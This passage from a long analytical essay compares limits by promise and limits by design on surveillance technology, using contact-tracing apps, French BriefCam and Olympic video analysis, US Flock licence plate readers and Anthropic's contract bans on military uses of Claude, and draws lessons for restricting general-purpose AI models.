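A limit by promise depends on people choosing not to break it or fearing punishment if they do, whereas a limit by design leaves them without the means to break it. Singapore's law was a much stronger promise than the minister's statement because it carried penalties and overrode other laws, but the ministry could still decrypt the logs and Parliament could still have added an eighth category of crime. Australian state police also obtained central records of venue check-ins on several occasions, according to *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021).

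Troncoso and colleagues, whose system closely resembles Apple and Google's, wrote that their server could "neither misuse the collected data for other purposes" nor be forced to hand over more. An early version of their plan included a second purpose, sharing data with researchers, but they removed it in May 2020. Their system would wind down on its own as patients stopped uploading keys, whereas a minister had to declare TraceTogether finished.

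Design limits can also fail. In April 2021 a company reported that some preinstalled apps on Android phones could read logs that might show whether the owner had received an exposure warning. Google had a fix available by early May and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Users also had to trust Apple and Google not to rewrite the software. But a government could not have obtained the contact data unless the two companies redesigned the system, whereas the Singapore police could obtain TraceTogether data with just a written order.

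### What the health authorities gave up

Singapore rejected the Apple and Google system because it gave contact tracers too little information. GovTech gives the example of three infected people who meet three others. The system can warn the second group, but tracers cannot learn who exposed whom, so they cannot reconstruct the chain of infection. Someone who carries the virus without symptoms may receive warnings about people he infected.

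GovTech was defending its own product, but GAO found similar losses in the United States. None of the nine states whose officials it interviewed collected data on who had received a warning. The states could not use the apps to see where the disease was spreading and had little information on how changing the risk formula affected the number of warnings. GAO found limited evidence that the apps worked, partly because the states had collected little data to protect privacy.

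The stronger protection also did not reliably win people over. Officials in six of eleven states named fear of government surveillance as a leading obstacle, although the apps recorded no locations. Most people cannot inspect a cryptographic design, so they have to rely on someone else's assurance, much as Singaporeans relied on the minister's.

### Could a general-purpose model have such a limit?

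The Apple and Google server cannot serve a second purpose because it never receives the necessary data. A general-purpose model is harder to limit this way because the abilities it needs for a permitted task are usually enough for forbidden ones too. The scribe, for example, must recognise symptoms to write them down. Instructions and filters make unwanted answers less common but don't remove the ability to produce them.

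Developers can do more with the system around the model. In the hospital's appointments assistant, the model could read a patient's message in her own words, while ordinary software passes on only a department, a date and a time from the list of free slots. Even if the model could recognise appendicitis from her description, the reply would have no field for a diagnosis, though the choice of department might hint at one. If the hospital never connects the assistant to its patient records, no request can make it search them.

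These limits are as hard to get around as the missing key in exposure notification, and they have a similar drawback in that they make the system less useful. For example, a patient who asks whether she may eat before her scan gets a list of free appointment slots. The more tightly the hospital restricts what the assistant can read and write, the less it benefits from using a general model. A chatbot sold for open-ended conversation could not work under such restrictions at all.

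The design of exposure notification restrains the authority that runs the server, whereas with a chatbot, the person who departs from the stated purpose is often the customer. If a company runs a model entirely on its own computers, the provider cannot read the company's conversations or hand them to the police, but it also cannot notice that a recruiter has started using the model to rank applicants. If the provider instead keeps records of what customers do, it must again promise not to use them for other purposes.

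## Video analysis software in France

In 2015, French police began using software from the Israeli company BriefCam to search street camera recordings. Such software can search for many different things because a street camera records whatever passes in front of it. TraceTogether recorded little beyond who had been near whom, which limited what the police could learn from it. BriefCam's software could do more than the police openly used it for, including recognising faces. Because this extra ability came with the product, the software resembles a general-purpose AI system more than Eurodac or TraceTogether does. In 2023 the French Parliament took a stricter approach to a related technology, the live analysis of camera images, by allowing it only for listed events and only until a fixed date.

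### Searching a recording

Suppose someone stabs a man outside a railway station at about four in the afternoon, and a witness remembers a red jacket and a rucksack. Without software, a detective has to watch hours of video from every nearby camera. BriefCam's software goes through the recordings, picks out each moving person and vehicle, follows them from frame to frame, and notes features such as colour, size and direction. The detective can then search for people in red who carried a bag towards the station between half past three and half past four. She can also search by path, such as for everyone who crossed a line she drew on the picture.

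The same product has an optional face recognition function, which can compare a photograph of a suspect with the faces in the recordings. Biometric Update's *French police may have been unlawfully using facial recognition since 2015* quotes a senior police official's email that lists the features BriefCam captures, including faces, licence plates and "gender, age, adult or child, size".

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a customer has switched on the face recognition function. Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of municipalities in Normandy, hired the firm CNPP to examine its installation after a court case in November 2023 over its use of BriefCam. CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique* treats face recognition as one function among several. Residents walking past the cameras could not have seen which functions were running.

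Switching off face recognition also restricts the software less than it seems to, because a detective who can follow a red jacket from one camera to the next may still learn where its wearer lives.

### Eight years without a declaration

French law allows investigators to analyse recordings with software after a crime, but the service that uses the software must declare it to the data protection authority, the CNIL. On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported in *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software* that the national police had been using BriefCam unlawfully since 2015. The article quotes internal messages which show that some officers knew the software had not been declared. One of them wrote in late 2020 that, for this reason, "it seems preferable not to talk about it". By May 2023 the police leadership had not carried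 out the required assessment of the software's effects on privacy either.

On 17 November the interior minister announced an inspection, and the gendarmerie, France's other national police force, suspended BriefCam and later uninstalled it. The ministry also sent the CNIL a document that had been missing for eight years, the commitment to follow the rules, and the CNIL acknowledged it on 15 December. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, the ministry maintained that this acknowledgement made the use of BriefCam lawful.

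The CNIL sent the ministry a questionnaire, received the answers in March 2024 and then carried out on-site inspections, according to its formal notice to the ministry (CNIL, 2024). It published the notice on 5 December 2024 and also gave notice to municipalities. In the accompanying statement, the CNIL (2024) reported that the police and gendarmerie had not used such software on live video. It accepted the analysis of recordings in criminal investigations, provided that the services followed the code of criminal procedure and declared the software.

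These findings support Disclose's claim about the missing declaration, but only partly support its broader account. The report of the minister's inspection, *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024), quotes Disclose's allegation that police had "actively" used face recognition for eight years without any control. Biometric Update noted that when the story broke, nobody had confirmed a specific use of face recognition. The lack of a declaration made the allegation harder to check, because the CNIL, the authority responsible for supervising the software, did not know where to inspect. It had told Disclose that it could neither confirm nor deny that the police used BriefCam at all.

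The penalty was also light. French law does not let the CNIL fine the state, so the ministry faced an order to comply and some bad publicity.

### Eight events and an end date

Six months before Disclose's report, Parliament had passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that allowed software to analyse live images from street cameras and drones. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 limited this to sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It banned face recognition, all other biometric identification, and automatically linking the software's results to other databases. The software could only alert an operator, who decided what to do. The experiment was to end on 31 March 2025.

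A government decree of 28 August 2023 then listed the eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going in the wrong direction
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people in one place
- fires

France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews laws before they take effect, had upheld the scheme with reservations in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). One reservation required the prefect, the state's local representative, to end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer applied.

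The list is much more precise than a purpose such as "public safety". An inspector who finds the software sending alerts about beggars or people running knows that it has gone beyond its permitted use. But the software can do more than the list allows it to report. To detect a man walking the wrong way down a corridor, it has to pick him out and follow him, and searching for someone in a red jacket requires mostly the same abilities. The list also does not cover searches of recordings, so a detective investigating a crime at a concert could still search the same cameras' recordings by clothing under the ordinary rules of criminal procedure.

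Some of the protections are also easier to change than others. Parliament wrote the ban on face recognition and the end date into the law, so only another law can change them. The government wrote the list of events and could add a ninth by decree.

### What the trial found

The law required an independent evaluation. In January 2025 the Comité d'évaluation de l'expérimentation reported that performance varied widely between types of event, operators and camera positions.

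The software did best at detecting people in forbidden areas and movement in the wrong direction. These are comparatively easy tasks, because an operator can mark the area or direction on the picture in advance. Its measurements of crowd density were less consistent, and it sometimes struggled to count people when there were very many, which is when an operator most needs the count. Crowd movements were hard to define and to detect. Abandoned objects produced many false alarms. For falls, fires and weapons, the results were too poor or too few to rely on.

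Senators examined the same experiment a month later in *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025). According to a summary published by the Sénat, the upper house, the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, but there were several reasons to extend the trial.

That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it also shows a weakness in the law. Parliament had asked for an evaluation without first deciding what result would end the experiment. A good result would have been a reason to keep the software, and an unclear one a reason to test it for longer. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026), the French Human Rights League (LDH) complains that the authorities treated the lack of convincing results as a justification for continuing. If Parliament had set a pass mark for each type of event, it could have kept the alerts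 about forbidden areas, for example, and dropped those about fires.

### The end date moves

| Date | Decision | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Law on the 2024 Olympics | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes down an extension in a transport security law | None |
| March 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | Constitutional Council upholds most of a public order law known as RIPOST | 31 December 2030 |

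The first attempt at an extension failed because legislators had attached it to a bill on transport security. Under the French constitution, an amendment must have at least an indirect link to the bill it amends. The Council found on 24 April 2025 that the extension had no such link, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that cited the ruling in a later case. The Council did not rule on whether the surveillance itself was acceptable. The 2023 authorisation had expired, and almost a year passed before a new law revived it. The end date therefore stopped the experiment for a time, but only because of the procedural mistake.

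The extension next appeared in a more suitable bill, the one on the 2030 Winter Olympics. Molac and Huwart (2025), in *Amendement N° CL22*, proposed deleting it, and Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement N° CL45*, proposed that it expire at the end of 2026. Both amendments failed. Members of the left-wing party La France insoumise asked that prefects publish each authorisation at least a month before it took effect. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° CL54*, France's Defender of Rights had warned that people could not in practice challenge these orders in urgent proceedings. An order published on a Friday, for example, leaves little time to challenge surveillance at a concert that weekend.

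The law on the Winter Olympics took effect in March 2026 and set an end date in 2027 for the renewed trial. By July, when the trial had barely begun, legislators were replacing that date. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale restored an extension to the end of 2030 that had dropped out of the RIPOST bill. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The law had appeared in the official journal by 1 September, when Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d'azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) described its effects on local authorities.

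The new law also extends the experiment beyond events. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that authorities may now use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will determine which buildings qualify, but the list was still unknown in September. La Quadrature du Net also asked whether the evaluation committee, which had doubted the software's usefulness, would continue its work.

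The length of each authorisation has grown too. The version of the bill adopted by the Sénat allows the software for up to three months at a time, renewable, at a place exposed by exceptional circumstances, and for as long as the camera permit lasts at a place at permanent risk. At places at permanent risk, live analysis would become a normal part of the camera system, even though it is still legally an experiment.

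### A longer test or a way to make it normal

The government's supporters argue that the first trial was too short. In a debate on the Winter Olympics bill in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, one speaker said that a 2023 law had left too little time to prepare for the 2024 Games, and that waiting again would repeat the mistake. The speaker accepted an end date before the 2030 Games because an experiment should not go on too long. The Assemblée nationale's report on the bill also mentioned that saboteurs attacked several high-speed railway lines on the night before the 2024 opening ceremony, though software watching crowds near a stadium would have done little about sabotage along a railway line.

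Supporters also argue, as the July 2026 amendment's explanatory note does, that the extension strictly maintains the experiment's purposes. That is correct if the purpose is to detect danger to the public. But cameras at a concert analyse people for a few hours, while cameras at a building at permanent risk may analyse everyone who passes it every day. The extension is a safeguard rollback in Naarttijärvi's sense, as are the looser conditions for police searches of Eurodac.

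Critics think the experiment was always meant to normalise the technology. In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), the opposition member Ugo Bernalicis told the government he suspected it planned to make the trial permanent whatever the studies found. La Quadrature du Net describes a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension is too modest to provoke a real public debate. *Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion by the national human rights commission (CNCDH), treats the trial as part of a longer growth in video surveillance that began with a 1995 law and had led to an estimated 90,000 public cameras. Molac and Huwart feared that renewal would eventually open the way to face recognition.

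Bernalicis was largely right about what would happen. Parliament extended the trial twice after a mixed evaluation, and the second extension came too soon for anyone to have learned much from the first. This does not prove that the government planned it in 2023, because officials who sincerely wanted more evidence would also have asked for more time. But wanting more evidence explains the later end date better than it explains the wider range of places. Molac and Huwart's prediction has not come true so far. La Quadrature du Net's account of the new law describes more places and longer authorisations, but no face recognition.

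The experiment has also become a model for other laws. The Assemblée nationale adopted a version of a bill that would allow similar software in shops, with live analysis permitted only to prevent theft and only until the end of 2027. Its report on the bill presents it as a continuation of what Parliament had done for the Olympics, with the same guarantees. In May 2026 a bill in the Sénat proposed to make algorithmic video surveillance generally available. Supporters can say that these bills spread the safeguards along with the software, while critics see them as the next small steps in widening its use.

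### A declared purpose and a closed list

A duty to declare a purpose suits a product with many functions, because the authority does not have to predict them all. The police can declare BriefCam for criminal investigations and then search by path one day and by clothing the next. But the duty depends on users coming forward, and in this case they did not. The regulator learned of the problem from journalists. Even with a complete declaration, an inspector would have needed records of officers' searches to see which functions they used on a given day. Much of the argument over American licence plate readers concerns this control.

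A closed list makes departures easier to recognise, and an expiry date forces supporters to ask Parliament again for permission in public, much as EU legislators had to do for Eurodac. In France the list has lasted better than the date, and debate since 2023 has mostly been about how long and where the software may run rather than what it may detect.

The list works partly because French law otherwise forbids the activity. The city of Nice used algorithms to analyse images from cameras at school entrances. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in *Nice* that it could not, because the law permits cameras in public places but does not authorise systematic automatic analysis of their images. A city therefore cannot defend a new use by showing that nobody has banned it. The default for general-purpose AI is usually the opposite, since a company may use a chatbot for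 anything that no law or contract forbids. A closed list of permitted uses for chatbots would have to prohibit most of what people now do with them.

BriefCam's face recognition is also easier to isolate than a language model's abilities, because it is a separate function that an administrator can switch off and an auditor can check. A language model that summarises CVs has no switch for its ability to rank the applicants. The nearest equivalent to a switch is a narrow product built around the model, such as the hospital's appointments assistant.

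Even a clear prohibition has to be enforced to be effective. French shops use software from Veesion and other companies to analyse customers' movements for signs of theft. According to La Quadrature du Net, the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have both found such software unlawful, and a parliamentary committee removed a provision that would have legalised it from the RIPOST bill. Shops are still installing it on a large scale.

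## Licence plate readers in the United States

In France, a police service that uses video analysis software has to declare it to the regulator once. American police who search the cameras of Flock Safety, a surveillance company, give a reason for each search. Flock's system logs these reasons, and the public can obtain the logs through government records requests. Since 2025, journalists and campaigners have used them to find out what happens when users are asked for their purpose every time.

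### Cameras, networks and reasons

Flock's cameras stand beside roads and at junctions. Each one records the plate, make, model, colour and distinguishing features of every passing vehicle, with the time and place, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The company has more than 119,000 cameras, according to WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026) reports that thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search and share the data.

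The police department that leases or buys the cameras owns the data and decides who else may search it. Most departments share widely, often with a nationwide pool, so other agencies might search one city's cameras hundreds of thousands of times a month.

A detective looking for a getaway car enters its plate, gives a reason for the search, and sees where and when cameras recorded the car. She generally doesn't need a warrant. Police who want to search Eurodac, by contrast, must first convince a verifying authority that the search concerns a specific serious crime.

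Without anyone running a search, Flock's system also compares each passing plate with "hotlists" of vehicles the police want to find, such as stolen cars. Nobody has to enter a reason when a plate matches. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one hotlist used nationwide targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. A town that reads only its search log would not learn how often its cameras produced these matches.

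### Searches for immigration officers

Flock marketed its cameras mainly to small towns, as a way to fight carjackings and find missing people. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media published *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, which reported that local police around the country were searching the network on behalf of ICE. Some had entered "immigration" as the reason for their search. ICE had no contract with Flock, so it got the data through officers who had access.

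Flock responded to reports that ICE uses licence plate reader data by saying that local agencies control their own data (Security Systems News, *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*). This is true of the department that runs a search, but less true of the towns whose cameras it searches, because a town can share data with other police forces without agreeing to help ICE.

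404 Media later found that officers of Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, who usually protect endangered species and investigate boating offences, had also made dozens of searches for ICE. Some departments gave federal officers direct access. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), at least eight agencies in Washington state shared their networks with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.

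### The Texas search

On 9 May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched about 83,000 plate readers for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, as Marcus reported in The Independent. Reporters found the search among many others because its log entry mentioned the abortion.

The sheriff's office said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death, and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. The sheriff repeatedly denied any connection with enforcing the state's abortion ban. Flock called media accounts "false", "misleading" and "clickbait".

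Documents that EFF obtained later contradict much of this account. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", recorded evidence of the abortion, and asked prosecutors about possibly charging the woman. The family may still have been afraid for her, and an officer can search for someone both to help her and to investigate her. But the records make it very hard to maintain that the case had nothing to do with a possible crime, as the sheriff had told 404 Media, according to 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'*

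The log entry prompted the inquiry, but settling it took case files and court records. Few people would have requested those documents if the officer had written only "missing person". EFF notes that in scores of other entries officers wrote only "investigation", without naming an offence.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois law had already prohibited sharing plate reader data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants since 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out* reports that the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit after the Texas search.

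Giannoulias's office examined a sample of 12 local agencies. It concluded that Flock lacked proper safeguards for data sharing and had been running a pilot programme with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency. Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot, according to the office's statement in the Wednesday Journal (2025). Giannoulias ordered the company to cut off CBP's access. Flock paused its pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency, nationwide.

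Giannoulias called the sharing a clear violation of state law. But an Associated Press report reprinted by Capitol Fax (2025) points out that he did not say CBP had been looking for immigration-related information. Illinois Times reported that the other side suggested CBP may have been investigating human trafficking or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement.

The disagreement shows how hard it is to enforce a law that depends on why someone wants the data. It was much easier for auditors to establish that a federal agency had access than to establish what its officers were trying to do. The remedy was to shut the agency out whatever its purpose. That is simpler to check, but it also ends any searches for trafficking victims that Illinois would have allowed.

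Within weeks, the audit also found that police in Forest Park had shared plate data with CBP through a system from another company, Motorola Solutions. Giannoulias's office told Motorola to help shut off the sharing, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. The 2023 law therefore had some effect once an official checked compliance, though for roughly two years before that it had not been enough on its own.

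### "idk"

On 7 May 2025, two days before the Texas search, an officer in Goshen searched 82,413 cameras belonging to 6,474 networks and entered "idk" ("I don't know") as the reason. Alajaji and Maass (2026) found this entry and many like it in their analysis for EFF, *The High Crime of “LMAO”*. An officer in Lake County, Indiana, searched more than 19,000 cameras and wrote "LMAO". Others typed insults or random characters, and the system accepted all of these entries as reasons.

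Dull entries are a bigger obstacle to oversight than the joke entries that attracted the most attention. *Cops Search Thousands of Flock Cameras for Reasons of ‘LMAO,’ ‘IDK,’ ‘Hehe,’* (Koebler, 2026) reports that thousands of officers wrote something like "investigation" or "test", or left the box blank. An entry like "hehe" at least draws attention to the search, while "investigation" looks respectable and could cover anything from a murder case to a personal grudge. Even a more specific word may reveal little. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) found searches whose only stated reason was "protest", though it notes that some may have concerned actual crimes at protests.

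After news outlets used the logs to expose searches for immigrants, protesters and the woman in Texas, government intelligence centres warned police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. Publishing the logs thus gave officers a motive to make them less informative.

Officers faced light consequences for bad entries. Some departments "counselled" them. One officer who had written "idiot" was not investigated because his department learned of the entry after the union contract's 90-day deadline for opening an inquiry.

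### Honest reasons and hidden ones

Many officers recorded purposes that residents might never have expected. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district, which has about 6,000 students. Some of these searches covered more than 5,800 networks. In all of 2025, police forces and Europol together ran only about three times as many searches of Eurodac as the Buford school police ran in those 15 months. EFF also found searches for background checks on job applicants, and 26 agencies that had used the network for noise complaints.

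Buford's school officials defended the practice as protection against families who lie about their address. The officers weren't hiding the searches, since they regarded them as proper police work. EFF calls the practice mission creep. It fits Koops's definition of function creep fairly well, because a crime-fighting tool came to be used for school administration without anyone having to announce a change.

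Log entries can also make a search look worse than it was. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background". Their chief told EFF that this was a poor choice of words, and that the search concerned a possible protective order violation discovered during a background check. An outsider cannot verify that explanation without the case file.

An officer who knows that a search is forbidden has reason to conceal its purpose. In the summer of 2024 a policeman in Orange City, Florida, looked up his former girlfriend's plate at least 69 times, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15 times, according to court records cited in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. The number of searches was better evidence of misuse than any reason he could have typed, and a colleague in the patrol car noticed what he was doing.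 *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches, many involving men spying on wives, girlfriends or former partners.

Stated reasons therefore work best when the people giving them think they are doing nothing wrong. They reveal disagreements about what the network is for, as in Buford, but are much worse at revealing deliberate abuse.

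### Flock's repairs

Flock has several times changed how it asks for and checks reasons. Its chief executive, Langley (2026), announced the largest set of changes on 13 August in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*.

| Control | Start | Main weakness or result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for forbidden search terms | June 2025 | Officers could enter "investigation" instead |
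| Case code for each search | July 2025, optional; compulsory by the end of 2026 | A real code may belong to an unrelated case |
| Drop-down list of reasons | Late 2025 | Ends joke entries, but an officer can pick a false reason |
| Audit tool that flags unusual activity | April 2026, optional; compulsory by the end of 2026 | Flock links its reviews to several arrests |
| Offence filter for outside agencies | Announced August 2026 | A false offence could defeat it |

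The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that the drop-down list simply shows officers which answers are acceptable. EFF calls the list a loss for transparency, because officers no longer describe their purposes in their own words. Under the old system, Buford's police might write "RV" for "residency verification". With a list, an officer making the same search may have to choose the closest option, and the public would learn less from the tidier log.

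The offence filter lets a city share its camera data with outside police for stolen cars and violent crimes but not for immigration enforcement. This improves on the older choice between sharing and not sharing. But the filter depends on the offence stated by the officer who wants the data.

Case codes are a stronger control because a reviewer can compare the search with the case file. If an officer uses a burglary case code to search for his former wife's plate, a supervisor who opens the burglary file can see that her car isn't part of the case. This only works if a supervisor checks. Langley says the system will let officers skip the code in an emergency and will flag each of those searches for review.

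The audit tool looks for abnormal behaviour instead of relying on stated reasons. Under the new rules, it locks the user out until an administrator has reviewed the activity. More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted it voluntarily by August. Langley says that recent reviews were "associated with" arrests of several officers. This is the best evidence that any of the company's controls works, but it comes from the company and does not show how many abuses the tool missed. The tool should suit a case like Orange City's, but an officer who needs only one search to find a woman will be much harder to detect.

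The administrator who reviews a flagged search works for the same agency as the officer who ran it. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* observes that many of the changes will depend on customers to enforce them. A department that approves of residency checks or of helping ICE has no reason to stop a search for either purpose, even if its officers describe it accurately.

### Laws, warrants and cancelled contracts

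States have begun to write their own rules. Missouri's, which the governor established by executive order, took effect in autumn 2026. Officers must state a "legitimate purpose", agencies must audit searches every month, and records unconnected to an active investigation must be deleted within 30 days. The governor wants the legislature to add serious penalties. A case in California illustrates why penalties matter. Police officials in San Jose said that an officer had searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, and had told the cousin where she was. The department fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because the state's laws on unauthorised searches do not cover plate reader data.

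Wyoming legislators considered a bill that would rely less on officers' honesty. Cameras could capture only the plate, and police would have to delete each record within three minutes unless it was relevant to an active investigation or showed a violation of the law. Deletion would prevent anyone from later looking up a former partner's movements, whatever reason they gave, but it would also prevent detectives from tracing a car that became suspicious only the next day.

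Flock has cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them. The ACLU said the cut could be a step in the right direction. Langley gives a practical reason for the shorter period, saying that over 90 per cent of police searches without a full plate happen within a week.

Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, called the August changes "window dressing". He thinks the basic fault is that police decide for themselves whom to search for, when a judge should decide by issuing a warrant. A judge would see the reason before the search and could refuse to accept "investigation" as a reason. Waiting for a warrant would cause delay, which matters when the police are looking for a kidnapped child. Flock says that it helped to find more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000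 stolen cars in July 2026 alone. Those totals don't show how many cases a warrant rule would have slowed, since hotlists can find a stolen car without anyone searching past journeys, and a law could make an exception for emergencies.

More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras between January and August 2026, according to a tracker kept by DeFlock, a group that opposes the technology. Switching off a town's cameras reliably stops new searches of them, but it does little about the rest of the network, and other companies sell similar equipment.

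Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, said that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen officers making "curiosity searches", because earlier police databases had the same problem. In product-law terms, this was reasonably foreseeable misuse. Yet Flock at first made its main protections against such misuse optional, and announced that all police customers would have to use them only after the scandals had become national news.

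### Searching by description

FreeForm, a newer function of Flock's system, lets users search with a description in ordinary words, whereas a plate search starts from a particular vehicle. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as examples. The software looks for matches in video feeds and, for vehicles, also in plate reader images.

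*On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes reporting by 404 Media that police have used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars. Searches included "person on skateboard", and some mentioned a person's race or signs of political affiliation. These searches usually cover fewer cameras than plate searches, though 404 Media found that some covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

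The function now lets police search for everyone who fits a description, without knowing whom they are looking for. The ACLU expects that searches could eventually cover anything the cameras capture. BriefCam offered French detectives similar searches by clothing, but Flock can extend them across the cameras of many agencies. A system that residents accepted as a licence plate reader can therefore gain uses that the name does not describe, without any new cameras.

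Auditors can sometimes see signs of misuse in a free-text query that they would not see in a plate number. A query about a political sticker is suspicious even if the officer selected "theft" as the reason. But a query about an orange vest might describe a burglar or a union organiser on a building site, and auditors cannot tell which from the wording alone.

### Reasons and prompts

A chatbot provider is in much the same position. It can learn far more about the task from a prompt than Flock can from a plate search, but the prompt may not state the user's aim, as with the question about parental leave. A provider whose contract forbids surveillance would have to guess whether a request to work out someone's daily routine from photographs came from a novelist or a stalker.

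An AI provider could require users to give a reason, as Flock does. The plate reader logs suggest how users would respond. A recruiter who did not know that the provider forbids ranking job applicants might well write "shortlisting", and the provider could then stop her, but if she knew the rule she could write "office work" instead. Most people using a chatbot for a recipe or a letter would find the question tiresome and soon answer with the equivalent of "idk".

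Checking the reason a user gives would be harder still. A police supervisor can check a reason against case files, and a large employer could perhaps link each request to a vacancy or a project number, but a private customer has no such record. Patterns of use, such as a large upload of CVs, could help with both kinds of customer, but occasional misuse would go undetected.

Outsiders would also find it difficult to discover misuse of chatbots the way journalists did with Flock. The journalists could obtain the logs because police departments are public bodies subject to records laws. A chatbot company's logs contain its customers' private conversations, and there are good reasons not to publish them. The company would usually have to discover misuse itself and then decide whether to act against a paying customer.

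## Anthropic's contract limits on military use of Claude

Anthropic, a supplier to the US Department of Defense, develops the general-purpose AI model Claude. Its terms forbade two uses. In 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it would accept no limits on how it used AI except those in the law. Anthropic refused to remove either restriction.

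### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic's usage policy lists prohibited "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a policy excludes certain uses without specifying what the model is for. In the EU, these exclusions may keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class if the provider's other materials are consistent with them.

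The list can also vary by customer. By January 2026 the policy for the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These limits caused no recorded alarm for about two years. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

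Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values.

### What "all lawful uses" permits

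If a use is always illegal, banning it outright has the same effect as banning only its unlawful forms. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If all such surveillance is illegal, as he suggested, Anthropic's clause against it would not have prohibited anything the law allowed.

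Amodei replied that some mass surveillance is legal because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Suppose an analyst buys the location records of every phone in a city and asks Claude to work out who attended which protest, where each person worships and whom they visit at night. Anthropic's clause would very probably forbid this, while an "all lawful uses" clause would permit it if the government's lawyers considered it legal. Parnell and Amodei may both have been sincere, since they seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance".

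The scope of an "all lawful uses" clause also changes with the law. If Congress banned the purchase of location records, the contract would stop allowing their use, and if Congress authorised more surveillance, the contract would allow more. The supplier has no say in either case, and may never learn how officials interpret the law in a secret programme. The clause is about as broad as a statement of purpose can be, because it excludes only illegal uses.

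Anthropic's clause keeps its meaning when the law changes, but it is also hard to apply in some cases. Someone has to decide where mass surveillance begins between watching fifty suspects, which doesn't qualify, and watching five million people, which does.

### What other suppliers accepted

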